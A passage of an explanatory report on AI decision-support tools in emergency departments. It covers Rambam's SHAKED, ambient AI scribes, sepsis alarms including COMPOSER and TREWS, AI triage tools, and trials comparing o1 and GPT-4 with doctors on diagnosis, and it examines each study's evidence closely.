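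Yesil attributes the fall in use from 68% to 30% to fatigue during shifts, but this can't be the whole explanation. Unless the rota changed, doctors worked the same shifts in the fourth week as in the first, so fatigue could explain lower use late in a shift but not a decline over the month. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the tool didn't help with.

Hours on shift are also an imperfect measure of tiredness. Late in a shift, a doctor has more patients waiting for results or a bed, and she may already have looked at SHAKED's advice about them. The department may also be fuller. One way to separate these explanations would be to compare two doctors facing the same crowd at six in the evening, one who arrived at five and one who has worked since ten in the morning.

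The odds that doctors would open SHAKED were about three times as high when they consulted radiology as for other decisions (odds ratio 2.98, interval 1.58 to 5.63). If this effect simply combines with the effect of time, the doctor in the example would open the tool for 31% of radiology consultations in her last hour, compared with 13% of other decisions. Shelly says that waiting for a scan, sometimes for hours, is one of the main reasons for long stays, so doctors have a strong incentive to get the request right. SHAKED's reasoning may also help them persuade a radiologist that the scan is urgent.

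### The hour that the developers say they saved

In the evaluation, patients stayed just as long with SHAKED as without it, but Shelly gave the Israeli press more impressive figures in July 2026. *משבץ מדומה לחשד להתעללות* (הדר, 2026), a Hebrew news report, quotes him as saying that SHAKED had already shortened the time to admission by an hour and specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The hospital's director, Michal Mekel, predicted that emergency department queues would soon be "a thing of the past".

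These results could both be true. Shelly was speaking after six months of use in the adult and children's departments, while the evaluation covered two units for four weeks. Time to admission also matters only for admitted patients. If the hospital admits one patient in four, saving an hour for each admitted patient would shorten the average stay across all patients by 15 minutes, which a study of 1,138 patients could easily miss.

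The consultation figures are easier to compare. The evaluation's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer, so a saving of 25 minutes lies just outside it. But the unit's average presumably includes patients for whom nobody opened SHAKED. If doctors used it for half of the patients and it made no difference to the rest, an average saving of 9.4 minutes would mean about 19 minutes for each patient it was used for, which is not far from Shelly's figure. The measures may also differ, because Technion UK describes the 25 minutes as time saved in waiting for a specialist.

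Even so, the evaluation deserves more weight than the press reports, because it had a comparison unit and they report none. Waiting times in an emergency department change with the season and the number of staff, and a hospital trying hard to shorten them may change several things at once.

### Why an accurate tool stays closed

SHAKED helps a doctor only when it shows her something she would otherwise have missed. Suppose it would improve her plan for one patient in ten and takes a minute to open and read. Because she can't know in advance which patient that will be, she spends ten minutes on each improvement. She may well think this worthwhile at the start of a shift, but she may not seven hours later, when six people are waiting for a decision and she probably most needs a second opinion.

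Research on older software suggests that it also matters when in the decision the doctor gets the information. Born, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 83 studies in *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*. They separated tools that alert the doctor from tools she has to consult, and noted whether the information came before or after she had a working diagnosis. The table shows how many of the measured outcomes improved as intended.

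| | Before a working diagnosis | After a working diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 6 of 20 | 35 of 40 |
| Tools that the doctor looks up | 8 of 9 | 1 of 5 |

Born and colleagues explain this by how much information a doctor has to handle. At first she has too much, and an alert adds more, but she will look something up if she knows she needs it. Once she has settled on a diagnosis, she has enough attention for an alert but sees no reason to look for advice. Some of the early alerts that did work prompted the doctor to do just one thing, such as order a particular blood test.

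If the same holds for SHAKED, doctors would use it when a patient puzzles them but not after they have decided on a diagnosis. Tired doctors may decide sooner, and late in a shift more of their patients already have a diagnosis. Either would produce a decline like the one in Haifa. But Born and colleagues did not study hours on shift, so this explanation is a guess. They also counted weak and strong studies equally, and their finding about look-up tools after a diagnosis comes from only five outcomes.

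Tools that helped doctors find or digest information in the patient's record did well at every stage, with 22 of 25 outcomes improving. SHAKED's chat function, which answers questions about the patient's file, is one such tool and may be the part that doctors would keep using longest. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a pilot at another hospital in which 18 of 28 senior doctors used an LLM to search patients' records every day for a month, and five gave up after trying it. But the regular users averaged only 2.3 conversations a day, so they too reserved it for a few patients.

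In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) also found that accuracy does little to explain which tools doctors adopt. Their systematic review covers 23 studies from 2015 to early 2025, none of which tested an LLM that generates text. Adoption was more consistently associated with integration into the electronic record, fit with the way doctors work, and doctors' involvement in the design. Of the 18 studies with enough information to judge, only three described a tool that was fully in use.

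One of the reviewed systems helped doctors fill in requests for scans by predicting what they were about to type, and warned them when a scan seemed poorly justified. The typing help made far more difference than the warnings. The share of requests that lacked the information needed to score their appropriateness fell from 81% to 45%, while the warnings changed only 0.1% of all imaging orders. Many of those orders would never have triggered a warning, so the 0.1% figure doesn't measure how often doctors followed the advice.

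Some advice had better results. An alarm that notified doctors of suspected heart attacks directly on their smartphones cut the time between arrival and reopening the blocked artery from 69 minutes to 61. In that situation, the doctor knows exactly what to do next, and a faster response clearly helps the patient.

Saleem and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, so their explanation of why some tools succeed is tentative. Integration also does not guarantee lasting use. *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), published by the hospital's American supporters, AFORAM, reports that SHAKED runs within the hospital's own clinical systems. Its use still fell. Even a tool inside the patient's record can require an extra step when the doctor is trying to skip steps.

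### Tools that write the note

An AI scribe removes a step from the doctor's work by listening to the conversation with the patient and drafting the note, which the doctor then edits and signs. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, 2026) compared 1,881 visits to Stanford's emergency department in which the doctor used a scribe with 8,463 visits without one. After adjustment for differences between doctors and patients, doctors spent 73 seconds less per visit on notes during the shift when they used the scribe, a reduction of 28%.

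Over 20 visits in an eight-hour shift, this would save about 24 minutes if the doctor used the scribe every time. Doctors used it in only 18% of visits, so the average saving was between four and five minutes a shift. They also spent nine seconds longer per visit on notes after the shift. Doctors decided when to use the scribe and tended to choose younger and less urgent patients, whose notes may be easier to write. This choice of patients probably explains little of the saving, because most of the doctors' other computer work did not fall similarly in these visits.

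*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examined 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments in one American health system. Clinicians used an AI scribe for 8.6% of the notes. The researchers compared each clinician's notes with and without the scribe and found no difference in editing time. But editing time excluded writing the first draft, which is the work a scribe takes over, so the scribe may still have saved time.

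Clinicians in that health system used the scribe little at first and more over time, whereas use of SHAKED started high and fell. About a year after the rollout, 202 of the 414 clinicians were active users of the scribe, and 77% of them used it for more than 40% of their notes. Only 20 clinicians had stopped using it. The likely reason for the difference is that at every visit a scribe drafts a note the doctor would otherwise have to write, while SHAKED helps her only when it gives her information she doesn't already have.

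This comparison is limited because neither scribe study reports use by hour of the shift, so tired doctors may neglect scribes as well. A year also gives clinicians time to form a habit, while the SHAKED evaluation ended after four weeks. With more time, its doctors might have settled into using the tool for a smaller set of decisions.

Shelly himself wants SHAKED to leave more of the thinking to doctors. *בני אדם טועים יותר* (שחף, 2026), another Hebrew news report, describes a conference in October where Shelly warned of deskilling, which he compared to the effect of relying on the navigation app Waze. He proposes leaving gaps in SHAKED's reasoning so that doctors have to supply a step themselves. This might protect their judgement, but it would also make the tool more work to use, and doctors are already unlikely to open the easier version by the end of a shift.

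## Sepsis alarms and triage scores in emergency departments

Doctors in Haifa had to open SHAKED to get most of its advice, and late in a shift they seldom did. A sepsis alarm, by contrast, appears on the screen unprompted. Some emergency departments also show triage nurses a computer-generated urgency level for each new patient. The alarm and the urgency level each reduce a patient's record to a single warning or number that takes seconds to read, but someone still has to decide whether it is right.

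### Sepsis and the first hours

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection, such as pneumonia or a bladder infection, damages its own organs. As it gets worse, blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little oxygen, and they can fail within hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of almost 49 million cases and about 11 million deaths a year worldwide. Antibiotics, fluids and procedures such as draining an abscess work better early, but early sepsis is easy to miss. A fever and a fast pulse usually mean something milder, and an elderly patient with sepsis may only seem confused.

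Older sepsis alarms follow a fixed rule. A common one checks temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count, and goes off when two are abnormal. Many hospital patients who don't have sepsis set it off. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that staff were turning off such alerts "without even acknowledging" them.

Newer alarms use a model trained on the records of past patients with and without sepsis. The model calculates a risk score from a new patient's vital signs and test results, and updates it as more results arrive. The alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

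### The arithmetic of false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alarm flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Staff mostly notice the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is how common sepsis is among the patients.

*Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm for early detection* evaluates a sepsis alarm in one emergency department, where severe sepsis accounted for 3.2% of emergency admissions. The alarm had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 89%. In 1,000 admissions, it would catch 26 of the 32 patients with severe sepsis, miss six, and go off for 106 of the 968 patients without it. Its positive predictive value is therefore about 19%, which means staff get about four false alarms for every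 true one.

If checking an alarm takes five minutes, which is a guess, checking all 132 takes 11 hours, or about 25 minutes for each patient with sepsis the alarm detects. The table shows what happens when sepsis is rarer or the alarm is more specific.

| Per 1,000 patients, with 80% sensitivity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Checking time per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
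| 3.2% have sepsis, 89% specificity | 26 | 106 | 19% | 25 minutes |
| 1% have sepsis, 89% specificity | 8 | 109 | 7% | 73 minutes |
| 3.2% have sepsis, 95% specificity | 26 | 48 | 35% | 14 minutes |

The same sepsis alarm is far more annoying when sepsis is rare, because a larger share of its alerts are false even though the software is no worse. This matters in an emergency department, where most patients are not ill enough to be admitted.

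A false alarm can still be useful. In that department, 15% of the admitted patients whom the alarm wrongly flagged for severe sepsis died in hospital, about five times the risk for other admissions. Many of those flagged were very ill with something else. But the alarm went off an average of 167 minutes after the patient arrived, by which time a doctor may well have noticed how ill they were.

### Epic and Johns Hopkins

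Epic, which sells electronic medical records to many American hospitals, includes a sepsis model in its software. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients. It had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 33, missed 67 and raised about 240 false alarms. Boussina and colleagues note that these results were substantially worse than Epic had reported. Models often do worse in a new hospital, which treats different patients and may record their care differently.

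Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which asks a clinician to assess the patient and confirm or dismiss the alert. Roy Adams and colleagues published an evaluation of it in 2022. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they started antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

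TREWS also produced many false alarms. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Prospective Implementation of a Large Language Model based System*, quote a sensitivity of 71% and a positive predictive value of 16.7% for patients not already on antibiotics. One in six alarms was correct, compared with about one in eight for Epic's model. The systems differed much more in the share of cases they caught, although the two studies tested different patients in different ways.

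The mortality result is observational, because prompt confirmation of alerts was not randomly assigned. All 6,877 patients had the alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones and has no group without TREWS. Clinicians might respond faster on quiet shifts, when patients also get better care in other ways. They might also take longer over patients with unusual symptoms, who are harder to treat.

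A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 patients with sepsis arrive on quiet shifts, where 12% die and clinicians promptly confirm the alerts for 80 of them. Another 100 equally ill patients arrive on crowded shifts, where 18% die and clinicians promptly confirm the alerts for only 40. Even if prompt confirmation did not affect survival, mortality would be 14% among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly and 16.5% among those whose alerts were confirmed late.

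Researchers can adjust for how ill each patient was, but crowding and the skill of the team are harder to measure. The comparison could instead understate the benefit of speed if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients. The TREWS result is good evidence that a prompt response is associated with survival, but weaker evidence that the alarm saved lives.

### An LLM that reads the notes

UC San Diego's sepsis model, COMPOSER, began sending alerts in two emergency departments in December 2022. To reduce false alarms, its developers designed it to label a patient "indeterminate" when the data are too unlike any in its training records. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* describes a test on another hospital's emergency patients, in which this design produced 78% fewer false alarms than a simpler model, but only 13.4% of its alarms were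 correct.

COMPOSER's alerts go to nurses, because a doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and will not see a message in a record she hasn't opened. The nurse chooses a reply, for example that she will notify the doctor immediately or that she doesn't suspect an infection. Boussina and colleagues found that each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses answered over half of the alerts by saying they would notify the doctor, and closed only 5.9% without answering. The mix of replies stayed steady for five months, so there was little sign of alert fatigue.

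Mortality among patients with sepsis was 10.3% before COMPOSER and 9.5% afterwards. Boussina and colleagues report a larger reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives among 1,152 patients, because their statistical model predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on that predicted rise. The forecast may be fair, since it accounts for the season and how ill the patients were, but if mortality had stayed at its earlier level, the estimate would be about nine lives saved. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison hospital without COMPOSER.

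In 2024 the team added an LLM to read the clinical notes, which the original model did not use. The LLM runs inside the hospital's secure system. When COMPOSER's risk score is high, the alert goes out as before. When the score falls in an uncertain middle range, the LLM extracts signs and symptoms from the notes, and the software compares sepsis with conditions that resemble it to determine whether to send the alert.

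Adding the LLM raised the positive predictive value on past records from 22.6% to 52.9% and barely changed sensitivity, which went from 72.9% to 72.1%. Going by Shashikumar and colleagues' figures, a 20-bed unit would have about four false alarms a day, down from 18. The results were similar when they ran the system on live data. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that there had been reason to suspect a bacterial infection in 31.

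In the test on past records, one in six patients had sepsis. If the system wrongly flagged patients without sepsis at the same rate in a group where only 3.2% had it, about 16% of its alarms would be right. The true figure would probably be higher, because a broader group would include more people who are obviously not septic.

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance (2026)* reports that, in practice, clinicians replied "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts, down from 25–30%. The median time to antibiotics was 112 minutes with the LLM and 140 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract gives no result for deaths.

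The lower rejection rate suggests better alerts, but clinicians may simply have trusted the new version more. The system also seems to have sent more alerts, with 2,539 recorded in the 20 months before the change (about 127 a month) and 1,978 in the eight months after it (about 247 a month). The number of rejected alerts therefore probably rose from about 35 a month to about 50, even though the percentage fell.

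### What is known about deaths

Few studies of sepsis alarms measure what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies looked at care or outcomes as well as accuracy. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies with 19,580 patients, in which the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Pooling doesn't remove the weaknesses of the individual studies, though, and before-and-after comparisons like San Diego's are common in this field.

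The results of randomised trials are less impressive. At a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the alert (46 minutes versus 50). *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* summarises another trial, which introduced an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in stages and in random order. Early treatment was about as common with the alert (39.0%) as without it (38.9%), and the alert had no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics.

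Trials like these are too small to show whether the tools reduce deaths. The Thai trial analysed 574 patients, but a trial needs about 6,400 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 8%, roughly the effect reported in San Diego.

The best evidence comes from outside the emergency department and from a much simpler tool. NEJM Journal Watch describes a randomised trial of about 60,000 adults on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert went off when a patient met two of the three criteria in a basic bedside score. Mortality was lower with the alert, and Critical Care Reviews notes that even a small effect matters at this scale, though it must be weighed against harm from false positives and antibiotics. The wards also trained their clinicians to respond to the alerts, which may explain part of the reduction in mortality.

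*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes the newest trial from San Diego, in which an LLM checked each patient's record at discharge against a federal standard for sepsis care and notified the doctor of anything missing. The trial randomised 66 emergency doctors to receive this feedback or not. Care met the standard for 82.9% of patients whose doctors received it and 70.1% of the others, but there was no significant difference in deaths or intensive care admissions.

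The trial had only 301 patients, so it could have missed a real effect on deaths. The improvement in care may also be smaller than it looks. It was largest for a required dose of fluid, and whether that requirement counts as met depends heavily on what the doctor writes down. Some doctors may have learned to record fluid they were already giving, much as clinicians in Nairobi may have learned to write notes that met AI Consult's criteria.

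Sepsis alarms can make treatment somewhat faster, and they probably save some lives in hospitals that respond to them well. No one yet knows how many lives AI alarms save in emergency departments.

### Why staff act on some alarms

Epic's model did badly in Michigan, but it seems to have helped patients at another hospital. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the hospital combined the model's warning with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The pharmacist had an obvious next step, getting the antibiotic ready, whereas a doctor with 20 patients who receives a general warning has to work out what to do and when.

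Accuracy still matters, because the more reliably an alarm leads to treatment, the more patients without sepsis are treated. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and gut infections, and a large dose of fluid can be dangerous for someone with heart failure. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a randomised trial of pages sent to clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was likely to miss a three-hour treatment deadline. The pages led to more patients receiving the recommended care, but laboratory cultures often found no bacteria, and doctors often stopped the antibiotics early. COMPOSER's evaluation did not cover the effect of its alerts on patients without sepsis, so its mortality figure leaves out possible harm to them.

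Timing also limits what an alarm can do. COMPOSER's developers designed it to predict sepsis four to six hours before the signs are clear. A warning that early gives the team time to act, but the patient still shows few signs, so a nurse may reasonably reply that she suspects no infection. A warning three hours after arrival is easier to believe but less useful. Staff can check an early warning with a quick, cheap test, such as one for blood lactate, which rises when organs are short of oxygen. It is harder to justify starting antibiotics on a weak early warning.

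It is less clear who should receive the alarm. In San Diego, the alerts went to nurses, who probably kept answering partly because each received few. Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* describes a trial of 25,668 patients that tests alerts to nurses, to prescribers, and to both. This should give a better answer than comparing different hospitals.

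### A suggested urgency level for the triage nurse

A triage nurse already has to decide how urgent each patient is within minutes, so a suggestion at that point interrupts less than a sepsis alarm does. In many American hospitals, nurses use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to level 5 for the least urgent. They consider how ill the patient looks, the vital signs and how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the patient is likely to need. Under-triage means rating a sick patient as less urgent than they are, and they may then get worse in the waiting room. Over-triage means rating a fairly well patient as too urgent, which delays someone who needs the bed more.

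The largest study of AI advice at triage appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025 and covered three emergency departments in one American health system. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support (2026)*, a follow-up on the costs, the tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and means of arrival to predict the chance of three events: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It suggests level 1 or 2 for patients at high risk of either of the first two, and uses the chance of admission to set the suggested level for everyone else. The nurse sees the suggestion with a short explanation and can choose another level.

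Across 174,648 visits in the six months before and after each department introduced the tool, the share of patients at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, and the share at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Nurses must therefore have followed the tool often, but this does not show whether they agreed with it because it was right. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. The saving is plausible because level 3 patients typically wait longest, while many departments treat levels 4 and 5 in a separate fast track that needs no beds.

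The departments also saw more patients, and revenue rose by $15.4 million, so hospitals have a financial reason to buy such a tool. Some of the researchers work for Danaher, the company behind it. This is another before-and-after study, and the departments introduced the tool between 2021 and 2023, when the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital. The three sites started on different dates, which makes it less likely that something other than the tool explains the results, but doesn't rule that out.

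Nurses put 22,721 patients in levels 1 and 2 after the change, almost the same as the 22,769 before it. Most of the shift was in patients moving down from level 3, so the time saving probably comes from less over-triage. The totals can't show whether under-triage also fell, because that depends on how many of the patients at levels 4 and 5 later turned out to be seriously ill.

A simpler rule may save almost as much time. Medical Economics (2026) reports a 13-week field trial of more than 11,000 patients at Mayo Clinic Arizona, which tested a protocol that uses ordinary triage data to decide where to treat each patient. The protocol shortened stays by 11 minutes and needed no new software.

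*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), a study from Istanbul, reports much larger effects. It compared an AI triage tool with two conventional systems, with 6,000 patients in each group. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes with the AI tool, compared with 25 and 35 minutes with the others. Patients triaged with the AI tool had 61% lower odds of dying in the department than those triaged with the worse conventional system.

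These results are hard to believe. The study excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, for whom triage could most plausibly prevent a death. It is described as randomised in some places and observational in others. In the group with the most deaths, 20% of patients were classified as being in poor condition, compared with 10% in the AI group, reportedly using the same criteria for every group. Either the groups differed from the start or the classification depended on the triage system, and either problem would make the comparison of deaths unfair.

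### When the nurse and the model are both wrong

Tests on past records suggest that a model could catch some patients whose illness nurses underestimate. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Hang Sheung Wong and Tsz Kwan Wong (2026) gave an LLM the Hong Kong triage guidelines and a database of 3,000 earlier cases to consult. The system recognised 124 of the 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, and the nurses recognised 117. It didn't advise anyone about a live patient, so the study can't show how nurses would have responded to its suggestions.

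In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) estimated that, in scenarios where AI made triage more accurate, it would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more. Three or four unnecessary escalations for each extra critical patient found looks worthwhile, but these figures are projections that depend on assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and no hospital has observed them.

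Adding a nurse's judgement to a model's prediction may improve accuracy little. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, as summarised by epocrates, nurses correctly predicted whether patients would need admission in 81.6% of cases, and a model did so in 85.4%. Combining the two was no more accurate than using the model alone.

The Hong Kong results suggest that nurses and the LLM often miss the same patients. The nurses missed 13 of the seriously ill patients and the LLM missed six. If the researchers used the standard test for paired results, the reported p-value of 0.02 implies that at least five of those six were also among the nurses' 13. The LLM would have been little help to those five or six people even if every nurse had followed it.

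This overlap is unsurprising, because both were working from the same information. A patient with a spinal abscess, for example, may arrive with back pain and normal vital signs. If the nurse chooses level 4 and the tool suggests the same, he goes to the fast track, where staff expect minor problems. The tool's explanation could make this worse. Saleem and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can raise clinicians' confidence even when the prediction is wrong, and report that less experienced clinicians have more trouble interpreting a model's output. The best protection for this patient is probably a nurse who checks him again while he waits and is willing to change the level she chose, even though the tool suggested it too.

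## A model against doctors on Boston emergency records

In the Hong Kong test, an LLM judged how urgently patients needed care. Researchers in Boston gave another LLM the harder task of diagnosing patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*), found that OpenAI's o1 did this better than two hospital doctors who read the same records. Its lead was largest at triage, where its diagnosis was right or very close for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the doctors.

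This comparison measures what the model can do alone, since no doctor used it. In other trials, doctors who could consult an LLM often still scored well below the LLM alone.

### Seventy-six patients at three points in their care

The team described its method more fully in an earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). From a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital, they randomly picked 80 patients who had been admitted from the emergency department to a general medical ward or medical intensive care. The published results cover 76 of them.

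The researchers took information from each patient's record at three points in their care. The triage record contained the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and means of arrival, and the nurse's note, urgency rating and provisional diagnosis. The emergency doctor's record contained the history, examination findings and reasoning, with blood results and scan reports. The admission record contained the ward team's own history, examination, assessment and plan.

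At each point, o1, the older model GPT-4o and two internists (specialists in general adult medicine) listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists, both members of the research team, read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then scored every list from zero to five without knowing its source. A list scored five if it contained the exact diagnosis in any position, and the researchers counted a four or five as a success.

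To disguise the lists, the researchers had another LLM spell out abbreviations, and they put every list into the same format. This mostly worked, since one reviewer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. But the first reviewer correctly identified the source of 15% of the lists, which means that when this reviewer did guess, the guess was right about nine times in ten. The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement, as the reviewers gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing their disagreements.

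The table shows how many of the 76 patients each reader got right.

| | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The model led the better doctor by nine patients at triage and by two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues report statistically significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. They give no confidence intervals for these percentages. With 76 patients, the margin of error on each is about ten percentage points either way, so the model's true rate at triage could be from about 56% to 77%.

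The doctors' results are more uncertain because there were only two doctors. On the emergency doctor's notes, their scores differed by nine points, almost as much as the model's 11-point lead over the better of them. Another pair of internists might have matched the model or done much worse.

The model did better with the triage record alone than either doctor did with the emergency doctor's notes, blood results and scans. It may be much better at working from a little information. But the scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list had a better chance of including the right diagnosis. Each doctor had to write more than 200 lists, and a tired one may have stopped after two or three diagnoses, while a model can easily give all five every time.

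### What the comparison leaves out

Brodeur and colleagues scored two internists who had never met the patients, rather than the doctors who treated them. Emergency medicine isn't the internists' specialty. Emergency doctors see far more patients at triage and might have done better, although they have less practice at predicting the diagnosis a patient will have after several days on a ward.

The model also relied on other clinicians' work. The emergency doctor's notes included her reasoning, and the ward team's notes included their assessment. Even at triage, the model had a nurse's provisional diagnosis. For a patient with vertigo, the model can use the eye examination only if a doctor has found room to do it and written down what she saw. The study therefore measures how well a reader can build on clinicians' notes. This is a fair test of a second opinion, but it doesn't show how the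 model would do if nobody had examined the patient.

The hospital had admitted all 76 patients, so the study did not test one of the hardest parts of emergency work, deciding who can safely go home. Suspecting serious illness in everyone would not lower a model's score in this study, but in practice it would soon fill the wards.

Diagnosis is also only part of an emergency doctor's job. Brodeur and colleagues write that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. A man who is struggling to breathe may need oxygen and close monitoring whether he has pneumonia or heart failure. A doctor who arranges that care has done the most urgent part of her job, even if her leading diagnosis is wrong.

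Catching dangerous diagnoses matters most, and the study does not show that the model does this better than doctors. In one of the paper's five other experiments, an early version of the model, o1-preview, worked from the triage stage of 18 teaching cases. It listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors did.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praises the paper but calls its press release too optimistic. According to the release, the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", but it had written second opinions and made no decisions about patients.

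### What the researchers want next

Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which would test such models in the care of current patients and track safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy. They also want studies of how doctors and models can work together on information that a written record leaves out, such as scan images or how distressed a patient sounds. The published paper drops the word "superhuman", which was in the earlier version's title. "In no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians," Brodeur said in DHInsights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026).

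The Nairobi trial was prospective in this sense, though its patients were mostly less ill. Diagnoses in that trial were rated better, but recovery did not clearly improve. A model that does much better than doctors on past records could likewise make little difference to patients.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and newer systems are probably better at diagnosis. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that works through a case step by step and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. However, M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study in which LLMs tended to settle on one diagnosis too early when several were possible. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review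 in which LLMs outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced.

### Two early trials with GPT-4

Two American trials tested what happens when doctors can consult GPT-4. The model is now long out of date, but the first trial raised a question that later trials have tried to answer.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose one and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval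 −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

Goh and colleagues did not expect GPT-4 alone to do so much better than doctors using it. They warn that the result does not justify letting an LLM diagnose patients unsupervised, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each case.

The group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested 92 doctors on management, which means deciding what to do for a patient. For example, a doctor who finds a lump in a patient's lung may have to decide whether to biopsy it now or later, based partly on whether the patient is likely to come back. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% on five cases, compared with 35.7% for those without it (adjusted difference 6.5 points, interval 2.7 to 10.2), and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about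 the same as the doctors who used it.

In the second trial, doctors with GPT-4 also scored about 12 points higher on questions about diagnostic decisions. The difference between the two trials' results may therefore have as much to do with the cases and the scoring as with whether doctors were making diagnostic or management decisions.

The scoring method for management also favored long answers, because graders gave marks for good suggestions and deducted none for bad ones. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit to 3.7 points, which was still statistically significant. Graders thought about 8% of answers in each group could lead to severe harm, so the extra suggestions do not seem to have made the plans more dangerous.

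Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same five cases to o1-preview, which had a median score of 89%, compared with 41% for the doctors who had used GPT-4. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critical letter by allenlimd, argues that the model's lead on these cases cannot be clearly attributed to better medicine. The objection is reasonable because the score rewards length. Still, doctors who matched GPT-4 might fall well short of a newer model if they used it in the same way.

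### Why access was not enough

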